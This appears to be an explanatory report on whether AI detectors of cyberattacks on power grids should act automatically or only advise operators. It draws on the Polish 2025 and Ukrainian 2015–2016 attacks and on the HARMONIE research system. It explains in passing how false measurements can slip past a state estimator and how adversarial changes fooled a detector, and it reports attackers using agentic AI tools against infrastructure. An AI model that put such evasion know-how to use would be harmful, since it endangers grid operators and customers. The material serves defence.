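# Automatic countermeasures or advice to the operator: responding to AI-detected attacks on the power grid

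## How a power grid is controlled, attacked and defended

A power grid is the network of power stations, lines and switching equipment that carries electricity from generators to customers. Utilities, the companies that run grids, can install software that looks for signs of a cyberattack. When the software detects a suspected attack, it can take a countermeasure by itself, such as blocking a network connection or opening a circuit breaker, or it can inform the operator, the person who runs the grid from the control room, and wait. A utility has to make this choice separately for each countermeasure, because mistakenly cutting off a town does much more harm than mistakenly blocking a contractor's laptop. The choice may also differ between a quiet night and a heatwave.

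### Supply, demand and frequency

A grid stores very little electricity compared with what flows through it, so generators must always produce about as much as customers use. The grid's frequency shows whether they do. Grids carry alternating current, which completes 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America, and large generators spin in step with it. When customers draw more power than the turbines put in, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning machines, which slow down, and the frequency falls. When customers draw less, the machines speed up and the frequency rises.

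After a sudden loss of generation, the frequency can fall quickly, at first by roughly *f* × *s* / (2*H*) hertz per second, where *f* is the normal frequency, *s* is the lost share of generation, and *H* is the number of seconds for which the spinning machines could supply full output from their stored energy alone. On a 50 Hz grid with *H* at 5 seconds, losing 5% of generation makes the frequency fall by 0.25 Hz per second. Some large British power users, including steelworks and cold stores, have contracts under which a device disconnects them when the frequency drops below 49.7 Hz. If nothing else reacted, the frequency in this example would reach that level in little more than a second. If the frequency keeps falling, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage and can end in a blackout.

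### From the control room to the breaker

Power travels at high voltage between substations, sites that hold transformers and circuit breakers. A breaker is a heavy switch that can interrupt the current in a line. Operators control breakers remotely through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which brings measurements and alarms to the control-room screens and carries commands back. To open a breaker, an operator selects it on a diagram and sends a command over a network to a controller in the substation, which moves the switch.

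Engineers use the term operational technology (OT) for SCADA, the controllers and all other computers that monitor or operate physical equipment, but not for the office computers that handle email and billing. Attackers often break into the office computers first and then look for a way into the OT network. If they find one, they may control the network the operator uses to see what the grid is doing.

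Much of what keeps a grid stable happens without the operator. If a tree falls on a line, the current jumps and a protective relay, which compares local measurements with set limits, trips the breaker. If a power station fails, the response comes in stages. The *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, defines primary control as the immediate response of individual devices to what they measure locally. The main device is the governor, which feeds more steam or water to a turbine when it slows. In secondary control, a central system sends new output targets to generators. PS-Wiki's *Secondary Control* (2025) quotes a NERC definition that also includes the dispatcher's manual adjustments. The central system needs fresh data. Under *Reliability Standard BAL-005-1*, a balancing authority, the organisation that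 matches supply to demand in one area, commits the most severe grade of violation if it designs its system to collect that data less often than every six seconds. In tertiary control, the last stage, the operator calls up further reserves.

The times for the three frequency stages below come from EEPower's *frequency control in a power system* and differ somewhat between grids. The relay's time is typical of a high-voltage line.

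| Layer | Response time | What starts it | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | About a tenth of a second | A local measurement crosses a set limit | Learns of it afterwards |
| Primary control | 15–30 seconds | A change in frequency at the generator | None |
| Secondary control | About 200 seconds | The central computer's calculation | Supervises and adjusts |
| Tertiary control | About 15 minutes | The operator's request | Decides |

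Some of this automation deliberately disconnects customers to save the rest of the grid, a measure called load shedding. Utilities also build remedial action schemes, pre-planned automation that changes generation, load or connections when a defined grid condition occurs. For instance, a scheme may shut down a generator when the line that carries its output fails. These schemes sometimes misoperate. Any objection in principle to automatically disconnecting customers without human approval also applies to the grid as it already operates.

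### What changes when the trigger is a learned judgement

A protective relay trips when it measures a dangerous condition directly, such as too much current, which overheats equipment whatever the cause. An engineer can specify the limit, feed a test current into the relay and confirm that it trips. An attack can't be measured directly, so a machine-learning detector infers one from patterns in past data, and an intruder and a technician on an urgent repair can produce the same pattern. The detector may lose accuracy as the utility adds equipment or changes its routines, and often nobody can work out why it gave a particular result. Unlike an accidental fault, an attack may also come from someone who has studied the detector and can manipulate its inputs.

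The American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, list most of these risks in guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), written with seven partner agencies. They distinguish passive AI systems, whose recommendations pass through people, from active ones that influence control directly, where a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They advise utilities to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and the delays that AI can add. They also say that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in OT.

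That is the closest thing to an official position on the question, but it leaves much open. The guidance covers every use of AI in industrial plants, and its worked example is software that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Waiting for a human does almost no harm in that case but may do a great deal during an attack. The guidance also uses the word "limit", which is weaker than "forbid". It lists autonomous defence of both office and OT systems as an example of AI use, though it places that example at the level of business networks, above the control equipment.

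### How attackers can disturb a grid

An attacker who has stolen an operator's access can log in as a legitimate user and send valid commands. In Ukraine in 2015, attackers opened breakers through the utilities' own control systems. Attackers can get in by simple means. *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025), in which the Virginia Department of Health passed on an alert from US agencies, describes groups reaching OT control devices through poorly secured remote-desktop connections. Energy was among the targeted sectors.

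Destructive software erases or corrupts computers and controllers, so the operator can no longer monitor or control the equipment. Attackers used it against Polish energy sites in December 2025.

False measurements mislead the operator or the automation into harming the grid. The attacker may alter readings slightly or replay old ones that look normal. Automation World's *Iran-Linked Hackers Target U.S. Industrial Control Systems* reports a CISA warning that attackers had manipulated the data on operator and SCADA displays in several US infrastructure sectors, causing disruption and financial loss.

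Attackers can manipulate loads or batteries without access to the utility's control room. If they control enough internet-connected heaters, car chargers or home batteries, they can switch them all at once. If the extra demand equals 5% of generation, the frequency starts to fall as fast as in the example of the lost power station.

### What an AI detector takes in and puts out

Detectors draw on two kinds of data. The first is network traffic, meaning which computers communicate with each other, when, and with what commands. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an advisory by the US National Security Agency and four other agencies about a common family of industrial controllers, lists signs to look for. They include connections to a controller from a machine that is not an engineering workstation, commands that change its settings outside planned maintenance,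 and the same probe sent to one address after another. A detector can learn a substation's normal traffic and flag departures from it. The attackers described in the advisory made this harder by disguising their scripts as legitimate monitoring tools.

The second kind of data is the measurements of voltage, current, power flow and frequency. Control centres already check these without machine learning. The laws of electricity relate the readings to one another, so a program called a state estimator can calculate the grid condition that best fits all of them and flag any reading that does not fit. In simplified form, the readings are *z* = *Ax* + *e*, where *x* is the true condition, *A* is the model of the grid and *e* is measurement error. The estimator calculates the best fit *x̂* and checks the mismatch *z* − *Ax̂*. An attacker who knows *A* and can alter enough readings can add *Ac* to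 them, for some chosen *c*. The estimate then becomes *x̂* + *c*, but the mismatch does not change, so the altered readings pass the check. This is one reason for interest in machine-learning detectors, which can also use the way readings normally change over time. Researchers at Moulay Ismail University in Morocco recommend machine learning for detecting such false data in real time, according to the trade publication pv magazine.

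A detector may output a score, say between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for more suspicious activity. It may instead output a class, such as "normal", "false measurements" or "unauthorised command". The utility sets a threshold above which a score counts as a detection. A score of 0.93 does not mean a 93% chance of an attack unless someone has checked the scores against real outcomes. Where attacks are rare, most high scores may still be false alarms, meaning detections when there is no attack. The score also does not measure how much harm the attacker could do or how much the countermeasure would do.

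### Four ways to connect a detector to a countermeasure

Suppose that at 3:10 a.m. a maintenance contractor's workstation starts sending commands that change settings on a substation controller. The utility has no record of planned work. The detector scores the activity 0.93, above the threshold, and the available countermeasure is to block the workstation's connection to the substation.

In advice mode, the system shows the operator a warning and may recommend the block but cannot carry it out. The operator, or a security colleague they phone, has to change the firewall by hand.

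In approval mode, the system prepares the block and carries it out when the operator presses a button to confirm. The operator should still investigate before confirming, which takes as long as in advice mode, so approval mode saves only the time needed to carry out the block.

In veto mode, the system announces that it will block the workstation in, say, 60 seconds, and does so unless the operator cancels the block. An operator who knows that the contractor is out on an emergency repair can cancel it.

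In automatic mode, the system blocks the workstation immediately and reports it afterwards. If the contractor was doing legitimate work, the block is a wrongful action, meaning a countermeasure carried out when there was no attack or against the wrong target. The operator then has to undo the block and restore the earlier state, which is called rollback.

If the operator doesn't respond, the contractor's workstation stays connected in advice and approval modes. In veto mode, it loses its connection after a minute, even if nobody has read the announcement. Veto mode therefore looks like approval mode on the screen but works like automatic mode when nobody is in the control room. Each countermeasure has its own mode, so the same detector score of 0.93 could block the workstation automatically but produce only advice about opening a breaker.

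### The pace of attacks in 2026

Official warnings in 2026 have largely been about speed. In June the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) estimated in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that AI would transform attack and defence in months, not years. In August the NSA and its partners reported that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States, with energy among the most targeted sectors. They judged this to be reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption.

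By autumn attention had moved to agentic offensive frameworks, tools in which language models run stages of an intrusion themselves. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). On 30 November CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents involving such frameworks, some at critical infrastructure organisations (MeriTalk, *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*). On 5 December the FBI warned of campaigns across several infrastructure sectors since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

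CISA and the NCSC agree that the frameworks exploit familiar weaknesses in familiar ways, only faster and against more targets. The NCSC adds that the tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect for now. Most figures for the speed of these attacks come from security companies, which have products to sell. MeriTalk cites research by one such company, Elastic, in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. The trade magazine POWER cites another, Palo Alto Networks, on AI-assisted attacks that went from first access to data theft in 25 minutes. The magazine contrasts this with the months or years that utilities can need to install a security update on substation equipment, which may require a planned outage.

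Neither figure describes an attack on physical equipment, for which the evidence is weaker. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes an intrusion at a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico, which the industrial security company Dragos analysed. The attacker's AI model identified a gateway to the operational systems as a promising target and tried to find a way through, but failed. Dragos found no sign that anyone had compromised the operational systems. The case for acting within minutes is therefore stronger for office networks than for breakers.

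Human decisions have not sped up to match. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. The FBI wants organisations to automate basic containment, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating systems, and to have staff review it afterwards, according to Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026). Martin reports that David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, thinks autonomous AI defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The two positions are compatible if the automatic steps stay simple and easy to undo. Revoking one password usually meets that test, but isolating a system may not, since on a grid it can cut the control room off from a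 substation.

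## What automatic blocking and human repair did in real attacks

The best public evidence on automatic and human responses comes from attacks on energy companies in Poland in 2025 and in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. At one Polish plant, security software automatically stopped a destructive program. Staff at another plant and in Ukraine restored operation themselves after the damage. None of these cases involved an AI system that switches power equipment, so they are much better evidence about blocking programs and connections than about opening breakers.

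The Polish attacks all took place on 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather. The attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar sites and two combined heat and power plants, one large and one smaller, which generate electricity and use the remaining heat to warm buildings.

### A large plant where software stopped the destruction

The large plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. According to the January 2026 *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, the attackers logged in that morning through a remote-access service that did not require a second login factor. They reached a server that manages the plant's Windows computers and used it to launch a wiper, a program that destroys data, across the network.

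Antivirus software did not detect the wiper, which was new. The plant also had endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors what programs do on each computer. It used canary files, which are decoys that no legitimate program should need to change. If a program starts to alter one, EDR raises an alert and can stop it. On 29 December, EDR halted the overwriting on more than 100 computers where the wiper was already running.

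A canary file triggers an alert only once the destruction has begun, so some computers may have lost files before the block. The wiper also worked fast because it overwrote 16-byte fragments at up to 4,096 places in each file instead of the whole file. If the software had waited for an analyst to approve the block, the wiper would have kept destroying files on every affected computer.

The attackers tried again the same day with altered versions. ESET, which makes the EDR product, found three versions in all. Their timestamps, which an attacker can forge, suggest that the attackers built the second at 13:17 UTC on the day of the attack and the third at 14:10. ESET believes that its product interfered with all three. The company has an interest in saying so, but CERT Polska also reports that the block worked and that a further attempt failed. Small changes to the code probably did not help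 the attackers because any program that altered a canary file would set off the alert.

The attackers used another method on the servers. They started at least one from their own small Linux system and overwrote parts of its disks with random data. EDR software installed in Windows does not run when a server starts from another system, so canary files offered no protection there.

Blocking the wiper automatically was appropriate because stopping one program on an office-type computer does limited harm if the alarm is false, and staff can restart it. The result does not extend to breakers, because ESET found nothing in the wiper aimed at industrial equipment, and the block was triggered by a simple rule, closer to the fixed limit in a protective relay than to an AI detector's score.

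Months earlier, people had time to decide how to respond. Between March and July 2025, an intruder explored the plant's network, took screenshots and opened files on computers with "scada" in their names. The EDR software detected a probable attempt to steal passwords from a computer's memory. In the second half of July, the intruder copied the network's account database. The plant did not shut intruders out for good, and similar activity resumed late in the year. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same group was behind both. In July, advice to the operator would have been fast enough if someone had acted on it by resetting the passwords and requiring a second login factor.

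### A smaller plant where staff did not recognise the attack

The smaller plant supplies heat to about 50,000 people. Its operators did not know they were dealing with an attack, but they got the plant running again quickly, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

Investigators needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had got into the plant. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, the attackers came from one of the hacked wind farms, through a private mobile network that the regional grid company used to communicate with remote equipment. On that network they found a controller at the plant that still had its factory password, and they used the controller as a gateway to the plant's OT network.

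On 29 December the attackers became active in the plant's network at about 5:30 a.m. and attacked the control systems at about 7:00. They put Siemens controllers into stop mode and locked them with a password, and a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system shut down. Maintenance was under way, so the staff assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. The staff reported the event for information only, but CERT Polska knew of the other attacks and investigated it as a possible attack.

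At about 7:30 the staff began restoring the controllers to factory settings and reloading saved copies of the control programs, which shortened the outage. But the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10 and could have tried to stop the controllers again. The factory reset also erased the controllers' logs, and Siemens confirmed that nobody could recover them.

If another computer had already held copies of the logs, the staff could have made a quick repair without losing evidence. Copying logs changes nothing on the grid, so software can do it automatically wherever the equipment allows.

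To keep the attackers away from the turbine, the plant would have had to block the gateway from reaching the Siemens controllers. Signs of the attack appeared well in advance, between 18 and 25 December, when the attackers tried to log in to the plant's firewall, scanned the network on a Sunday and connected to three Siemens controllers on Christmas Day. Approval mode would have been enough at that point if someone had been on duty over the holiday to approve the block.

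On the morning of the attack, about 90 minutes passed between the first activity and the attack on the control systems. That was enough time for a person to approve a block, but they might well have refused. Staff who blamed a contractor for a stopped turbine would have had the same reason to dismiss a warning about unusual commands, or to cancel a block in veto mode. An automatic block would not have depended on their guess. It could have rejected only the connections from the gateway to the Siemens controllers and left the gateway's link to the grid company in place. CERT Polska recommends permanently blocking all connections except those the plant needs, a stricter measure that requires no detector.

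### Wind and solar sites that lost remote control but kept generating

The attackers partly automated the attack on the wind and solar sites, working through the devices in order of network address. They loaded corrupted software onto some of the controllers that connect the sites to the grid company's control room, and deleted the files on others. The grid company could no longer control the sites remotely, but the sites kept generating power. Analyses cited by CERT Polska indicate that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 sites had stopped.

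A utility might want to disconnect a site automatically when its controller stops responding. In this case that would have cut off 30 sites the attackers had left running. The choice is harder where the attackers also damaged protective relays, as they did in two cases, because equipment without protection may be more dangerous running than switched off. Lee and Conway, who both investigated the 2015 attack in Ukraine, argue in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that a utility might reasonably switch off a line if it detects an attacker manipulating equipment, just as utilities do when wildfire risk is high. Advice mode fits this decision best because the operator has to know what else depends on the line. Without remote control, the operator would probably have had to send a crew.

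Blocking the corrupted software would have been more useful than disconnecting the sites. The attackers had administrator rights on each site's firewall and could have removed a block there, so the controllers themselves would have had to reject the software. Some could check the digital signature on new software, but nobody had switched the check on, and a known flaw could have let the attackers bypass it.

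At some sites, a non-default administrator password protected the computer that displays the state of the substation, because the attackers failed to log in. The wiper used at the large plant also ran on other display computers and damaged their data. CERT Polska does not say what security software those computers had, so comparing them with the plant is not a fair test of canary files.

At every site with one make of controller, the attackers scanned the network and tried to log in on 25 December. A warning in advice mode would have given the owners four days to change the default passwords before the attack.

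### Ukraine in 2015: operators locked out of their workstations

On 23 December 2015, attackers struck three Ukrainian distribution companies within 30 minutes of each other and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The US government's account, ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), is based on interviews with staff because the investigators could not review the technical evidence. The attackers took over the operators' workstations with remote-access tools the companies had installed. The operators' keyboards and mice stopped working, but the operators could watch the attackers' actions on their screens. The attackers also sent some breaker commands from their own computers, through a remote connection to the control server. In total, they operated breakers at more than 50 substations.

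The attackers also made recovery harder. They changed passwords, erased computers and corrupted the devices that carry commands to the substations, so the companies could not close the breakers remotely even from a working computer. At one company they disabled the internal telephone system.

The companies restored supply by switching to manual operation. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information, reports that one company's outage affected 30 substations and lasted three hours. The longest outages lasted up to six hours, according to SecurityWeek. ICS-CERT found that the companies had no plan for such an attack but recovered quickly because their staff had experience of running the grid by hand. It warned that US utilities generally rely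 more on automation. Supply returned within hours, but the companies went without their automation for almost a year, according to Lee and Conway.

Once the breakers began to open, the operators could see the attack without a detector, but they needed a way to stop it that did not depend on their workstations. SANS and E-ISAC proposed that the control software ask the operator to confirm commands. But if the request appears on a workstation the attacker controls, the attacker can confirm it. Approval and veto modes have the same weakness, since the attacker could decline a countermeasure or cancel it. Either mode therefore needs a separate device that the attacker cannot reach.

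SANS and E-ISAC also suggest limiting each workstation to one part of the grid, a permanent setting that works even if nobody notices the attack. They advise utilities to prepare to cut remote access and to pause commands from computers they no longer trust. Cutting remote access to a staffed control room usually does little harm, so it is a reasonable candidate for automatic mode. Pausing commands is riskier because the operators also lose remote control and have to send crews to the substations. The Ukrainian companies had to work by hand anyway, but after a false alarm the pause could delay the response to an ordinary fault, so pausing is better suited to approval mode on a separate device.

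The defenders also had earlier opportunities to respond. At one company the attackers began by creating new accounts and giving them privileges. ICS-CERT thinks monitoring would have alerted the administrators weeks before the attack, which is ample time for advice mode. At another company the attackers scheduled a power cut to the main data centre 30 minutes before they opened the first breaker. Veto mode would have suited this case, because the software could have announced that it would cancel the unexplained shutdown and done so unless someone objected.

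The US team interviewed staff at six organisations. Only one had followed ICS-CERT's recommendations for monitoring control networks, and it was not among the three that lost power. Monitoring may have helped, but one organisation is too few to show it.

### Ukraine in 2016: a program with a timer

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, an attack on a transmission substation outside Kyiv cut the city's power consumption at that hour by about a fifth, UNIAN reported. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016), the head of the grid company Ukrenergo says staff switched the equipment to manual mode, began restoring supply 30 minutes later and finished within an hour and 15 minutes.

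This time a program, which researchers call CRASHOVERRIDE or Industroyer, probably sent the breaker commands. Lee and Conway say the program could do in 45 seconds what took 20 people 45 minutes in 2015. The comparison is loose because the 2016 attack centred on a single substation, but a person has no time to approve anything in 45 seconds.

E-ISAC's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) rated the program's role in the outage only as "possibly true", because Ukrenergo had not confirmed it. Slowik's *Anatomy of an attack* (2018) later reconstructed the preparations from logs and other traces from the affected network, which makes the evidence for that role much stronger. The first two columns below follow that reconstruction. The countermeasures and modes are judgements based on the time left and how easily staff could undo each step.

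| Date in December 2016 | What the attackers did | Countermeasure that could have helped | Suitable mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Created two accounts, gave them privileges and switched off logging, all within about a minute | Suspend the accounts | Approval |
| 12 | Tried one username and password on more than 100 computers | Stop the server they were using from logging in to others | Approval |
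| 16–17 | Copied the program to computers that could reach substation equipment and set it to start at a fixed time | Prevent unknown programs from running on these computers | Automatic |
| 17 | The program sent the breaker commands | Reject breaker commands from computers that do not normally send them | Automatic |

Slowik found that the attackers relied mainly on stolen passwords, scripts and ordinary system commands before they deployed the final program. Antivirus software would have had little to detect, but a detector based on the network's normal behaviour would have had more than two weeks of unusual activity to examine.

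Only the countermeasure in the last row acts on commands to power equipment. It leaves every breaker in its current position, and protective relays can still trip, so it is milder than opening or closing a breaker. It would fail if the attackers ran the program on a computer that normally sends commands. If the utility had not listed a backup control computer, the block could also stop an operator from opening a breaker in an emergency. The 2016 attack shows why the block would have to be automatic, but it is no evidence that the block would work.

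Quick manual repair can be dangerous too. Dragos describes how the attackers also tried to disable protective relays, probably to cause physical damage. The attempt failed, but if it had succeeded, staff who began restoring supply after half an hour might have reconnected lines without working protection. A warning in advice mode that a relay had stopped responding would have given them a reason to check it before closing the breaker.

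## Listing the possible countermeasures and the harm each does when applied by mistake

The modes suggested for the attacks in Poland and Ukraine depended partly on how easily staff could undo each step. Nobody can judge that well during an alert in the middle of the night, so the utility needs to list in advance every step its system could take and the harm each would cause if there were no attack.

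The list starts with everything the system's accounts and connections allow it to do, which may be more than the utility intended. For example, software with administrator rights on a firewall can block all traffic as well as a single address. Each row should name both a countermeasure and its target, because the same firewall command can block a contractor's laptop or the backup control centre. The people who depend on the target then describe what they would lose if it became unavailable without warning, first on an ordinary day and then in the worst conditions they expect, such as a heatwave with a major line out for repair.

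Engineers can calculate much of the harm from mistaken actions on power equipment. In *An AI-based Approach for Scalable Cyber-physical Optimal Response in Power Systems*, Sun, Hossain-McKenzie and colleagues use the relation Δ*V* = ΨΔ*Q*, where Δ*Q* is a change in reactive power (the part of the power that supports voltage without delivering energy), Δ*V* is the resulting voltage change, and the matrix Ψ comes from a grid model. They also list network devices that a response program might disconnect, such as routers, operator displays and firewalls, but they found no comparable way to characterise network controls and no strategy for choosing between network actions. For network actions, a utility has to trace by hand what depends on each connection, then test the answer during planned maintenance.

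### Network measures and the view from the control room

The times in this table and the next are rough estimates, which a utility should replace with times it has measured.

| Countermeasure | Benefit in an attack | Harm if there is no attack | How far the harm spreads | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End a remote session | Interrupts an intruder using a stolen login | Interrupts legitimate work, perhaps halfway through a settings change | One user and the device they were changing | Minutes, by logging in again |
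| Quarantine a computer | Keeps an intruder or a destructive program from reaching other machines | Stops every service the computer provides | One desk for a laptop, the whole control room for a SCADA server | Minutes to reconnect, longer if its data has fallen behind |
| Reroute traffic | Keeps data flowing around a compromised device | May overload or slow the remaining links | Every substation that shares those links | Minutes, if staff saved the old routes |
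| Cut off a substation's communications | Keeps remote commands from reaching its breakers | Operator can neither see nor control the substation | One substation, and its neighbours if a fault follows | Minutes over a separate link, otherwise as long as a crew needs to get there |
| Reset a controller | Removes an intruder's changes | Stops the equipment it controls and may erase logs | The equipment and everything that depends on it | Minutes for the controller, possibly hours for the equipment |

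These measures can do harm even though none of them opens or closes a breaker directly, because the operator sees the grid through the same network. If the system quarantines a SCADA server, the operator's screens may go blank or keep showing the last values received while a line overloads. The central computer that adjusts generators also loses measurements, so one mistaken block can weaken frequency control over a wide area.

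Fragkos, Blakely and colleagues, in *Cyber-Physical Data Fusion & Threat Detection with LSTM-Based Autoencoders in the Grid*, emulated a small grid in which a lost command mattered more than the original fault. The grid lost a generator and a line, and the control centre ordered load shedding. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic, kept the order from taking effect at one substation, and the frequency became unstable. A defender who cut off that substation by mistake would have blocked the same order.

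A narrower block does less harm. Some firewalls can read the control protocol and reject commands while letting measurements through, so the operator loses remote control but can still monitor the substation. The inventory should therefore list this countermeasure separately.

### Power measures and the state of the grid

| Countermeasure | Benefit in an attack | Harm if there is no attack | How far the harm spreads | Rollback |
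|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore a suspect measurement | Keeps false data out of control decisions | Hides a true reading, perhaps the first sign of a fault | Every calculation that uses the reading | Seconds, but not for decisions already taken without it |
| Change generation | Restores balance or relieves an overloaded line | Disturbs a balanced grid and may overload a line | Frequency across the connected grid | Minutes for a small change, hours or longer after a shutdown |
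| Shed load | Stops a fall in frequency or an overload | Cuts off customers for no reason | Everyone on the disconnected circuits | Minutes to hours, often in stages |
| Island an area | Keeps trouble on one side of the boundary | May leave the area short of power | The island and the grid it has left | Minutes if both sides stay stable, hours after a blackout |
| Open a breaker | Disconnects equipment that an attacker is endangering | Removes a healthy line, generator or supply | From no customers to a wide area, depending on what else is out | Seconds to close, possibly hours for equipment that stopped |

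Ignoring a single measurement is often the mildest of these countermeasures. In the state estimator's equation *z* = *Ax* + *e*, each ignored reading removes one row from *z* and from *A*. The estimator can still calculate the grid's condition *x* as long as the remaining rows determine it. If the system ignores too many readings from one area, the operator loses both the raw values and the estimate of that area's condition.

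Islanding can lead to load shedding within a second. Suppose the system separates an area that was importing a fifth of its power. With *f* at 50 Hz, *s* at 0.2 and *H* at 5 seconds, the formula gives an initial fall in frequency of 1 Hz per second. The area would need to disconnect customers almost at once to avoid a blackout, so the row for islanding should also include the harm of load shedding.

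The harm from opening a breaker depends most on what else is out of service. In *Harmonized Automatic Relay Mitigation of Nefarious Intentional Events (HARMONIE)* (2022), Hossain-McKenzie, Jacobs and colleagues modelled a grid with nine buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. When the grid lost the generation at bus 1 and the line between buses 6 and 9, the line between buses 5 and 7 overloaded and voltages dropped. If a system opened the line between buses 6 and 9 by mistake while the generator was out for maintenance, the grid would end up in the same state. The breaker for that line therefore needs two rows, one for normal operation and one for times when the generator is unavailable.

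### Why closing the breaker again may not undo the harm

Engineers may call a countermeasure reversible because they can reverse the command. For the people and machines affected, the interruption lasts

*T* = *t*(notice) + *t*(undo) + *t*(restart),

where the terms are the time to recognise the mistake, the time to reverse the command, and the time for everything that stopped to work again. Suppose an operator needs ten minutes to establish that there was no attack and one minute to close a breaker, but a steam turbine behind it needs eight hours to restart. The inventory would be badly misleading if it gave the rollback time as one minute.

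After a shutdown, a battery can often reconnect within minutes, but a large steam unit that has cooled may need most of a day because engineers have to warm its thick metal parts slowly to avoid cracking them. Pumps, water treatment and factory processes have their own restart procedures. A mistaken controller reset at the smaller Polish plant could have stopped its turbine, as the attack did.

The operator cannot always reverse a disconnection just by closing a switch. When power returns after a long outage in cold weather, heaters that normally run at different times all switch on together, so demand can be higher than before the outage and the operator may have to reconnect one district at a time. An island has to match the main grid's frequency, voltage and phase before the breaker between them can close safely.

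Restoring power can't undo some harm, such as a factory's spoiled batch or the hours a patient's medical equipment at home had no power. The controller logs that the Polish staff erased are also permanently lost. If the system cuts a substation's only communication link, the operator can't use that link to send the command to restore it. The utility needs a separate route or a crew, and should time a real reconnection before it enters a figure for how long one takes.

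### HARMONIE: one program for network and power responses

Sandia National Laboratories and Texas A&M University developed HARMONIE, which combines measures from both tables in one program. It is a special protection scheme, also called a remedial action scheme, but it uses machine learning to classify disturbances as they occur.

The final version examined 32 seconds of data at a time. It averaged network traffic and electrical measurements over one-second windows that started half a second apart, which gave 64 overlapping samples. A neural network then calculated one score for a network disturbance and one for a power disturbance, which together gave four classes: normal, network, power, or both. A positive score meant that a disturbance had occurred at some point in the 32 seconds.

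The class narrows the choice of countermeasure but doesn't provide all the details needed to apply it. "Network disturbance" suggests changing the firewall but doesn't identify the computer to block, and "power disturbance" suggests switching lines, changing generation or shedding load but not how much. HARMONIE used other programs for those details. One, autoRAS, grouped similar overloads and calculated a response for each group. The developers also wanted HARMONIE to determine whether speed, precision or security mattered most in each case, but they left this largely unexplored.

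Hossain-McKenzie and colleagues tried the responses on the emulated nine-bus grid. In the first test, they blocked a denial-of-service attacker at the firewall, and message times returned to roughly normal. In the second, the grid lost a generator and a line, and shedding load at two buses removed the overloads. In the third, which combined the two, the attack stopped the load-shedding command from arriving until the firewall blocked the attacker. Order therefore matters when listing countermeasures, because a drastic power measure may work only after a network measure that does little harm.

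These tests barely measured the harm a mistaken countermeasure can do. The team applied the firewall rule when there was no attack, and message times stayed about the same, but the rule blocked the attacker's address. Blocking a legitimate control computer would have had a very different effect. Power measures can also cause harm without solving the problem. In separate work with autoRAS, some lines remained overloaded after the recommended action.

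A larger test, on a 39-bus grid, used false measurements at one substation. The team couldn't get its state estimator to work with the simulator in time, so it assumed that detection had succeeded and tested only the response. The routing program isolated the substation and sent other traffic around it. The test showed that the response could run, but not that HARMONIE would have chosen the right substation. The false data had caused only small variations, so isolating the substation might have done more immediate harm than the attack.

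### A perfect validation score and less perfect tests

The final HARMONIE model separated disturbed from undisturbed samples perfectly on its validation data, which the team held back during training to check progress, but the team had no independent test set. The full dataset had 600 samples, 444 of them without a disturbance, and the only events were a denial-of-service attack, a line outage and a combination of the two.

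Hossain-McKenzie and colleagues ran each simulation once and divided the samples at random, so samples from the same run almost certainly appeared in both the training and the validation data. That makes the task much easier than recognising an attack on another day. They warn against reading too much into the result. When they distorted the training samples, partly with changes designed to fool the model, it missed about a quarter of the disturbances.

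The tests on separate data used earlier models. In *Adaptive, Cyber-Physical Special Protection Schemes to Defend the Electric Grid*, Hossain-McKenzie, Calzada and colleagues used 50 two-minute recordings and kept ten for testing. They included harder events, such as a false command to open a breaker. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a disturbed sample scores higher than an undisturbed one, with 0.5 no better than guessing. The best model reached 0.95 for network disturbances and 0.92 for power disturbances. With only about three recordings to train on, the AUC fell to 0.52 and 0.60.

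The later perfect score may reflect a better model, easier events or the overlap between samples, and the published results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. They also don't show how the model would perform on a utility's own grid. The scores therefore don't justify leaving the "harm if there is no attack" column blank.

### Relay voting as protection against a wrongful trip

HARMONIE also included a way to make it less likely that a breaker opens or load is shed by mistake. Several relays compare information and vote, so one faulty or hacked relay can't trigger either action by itself.

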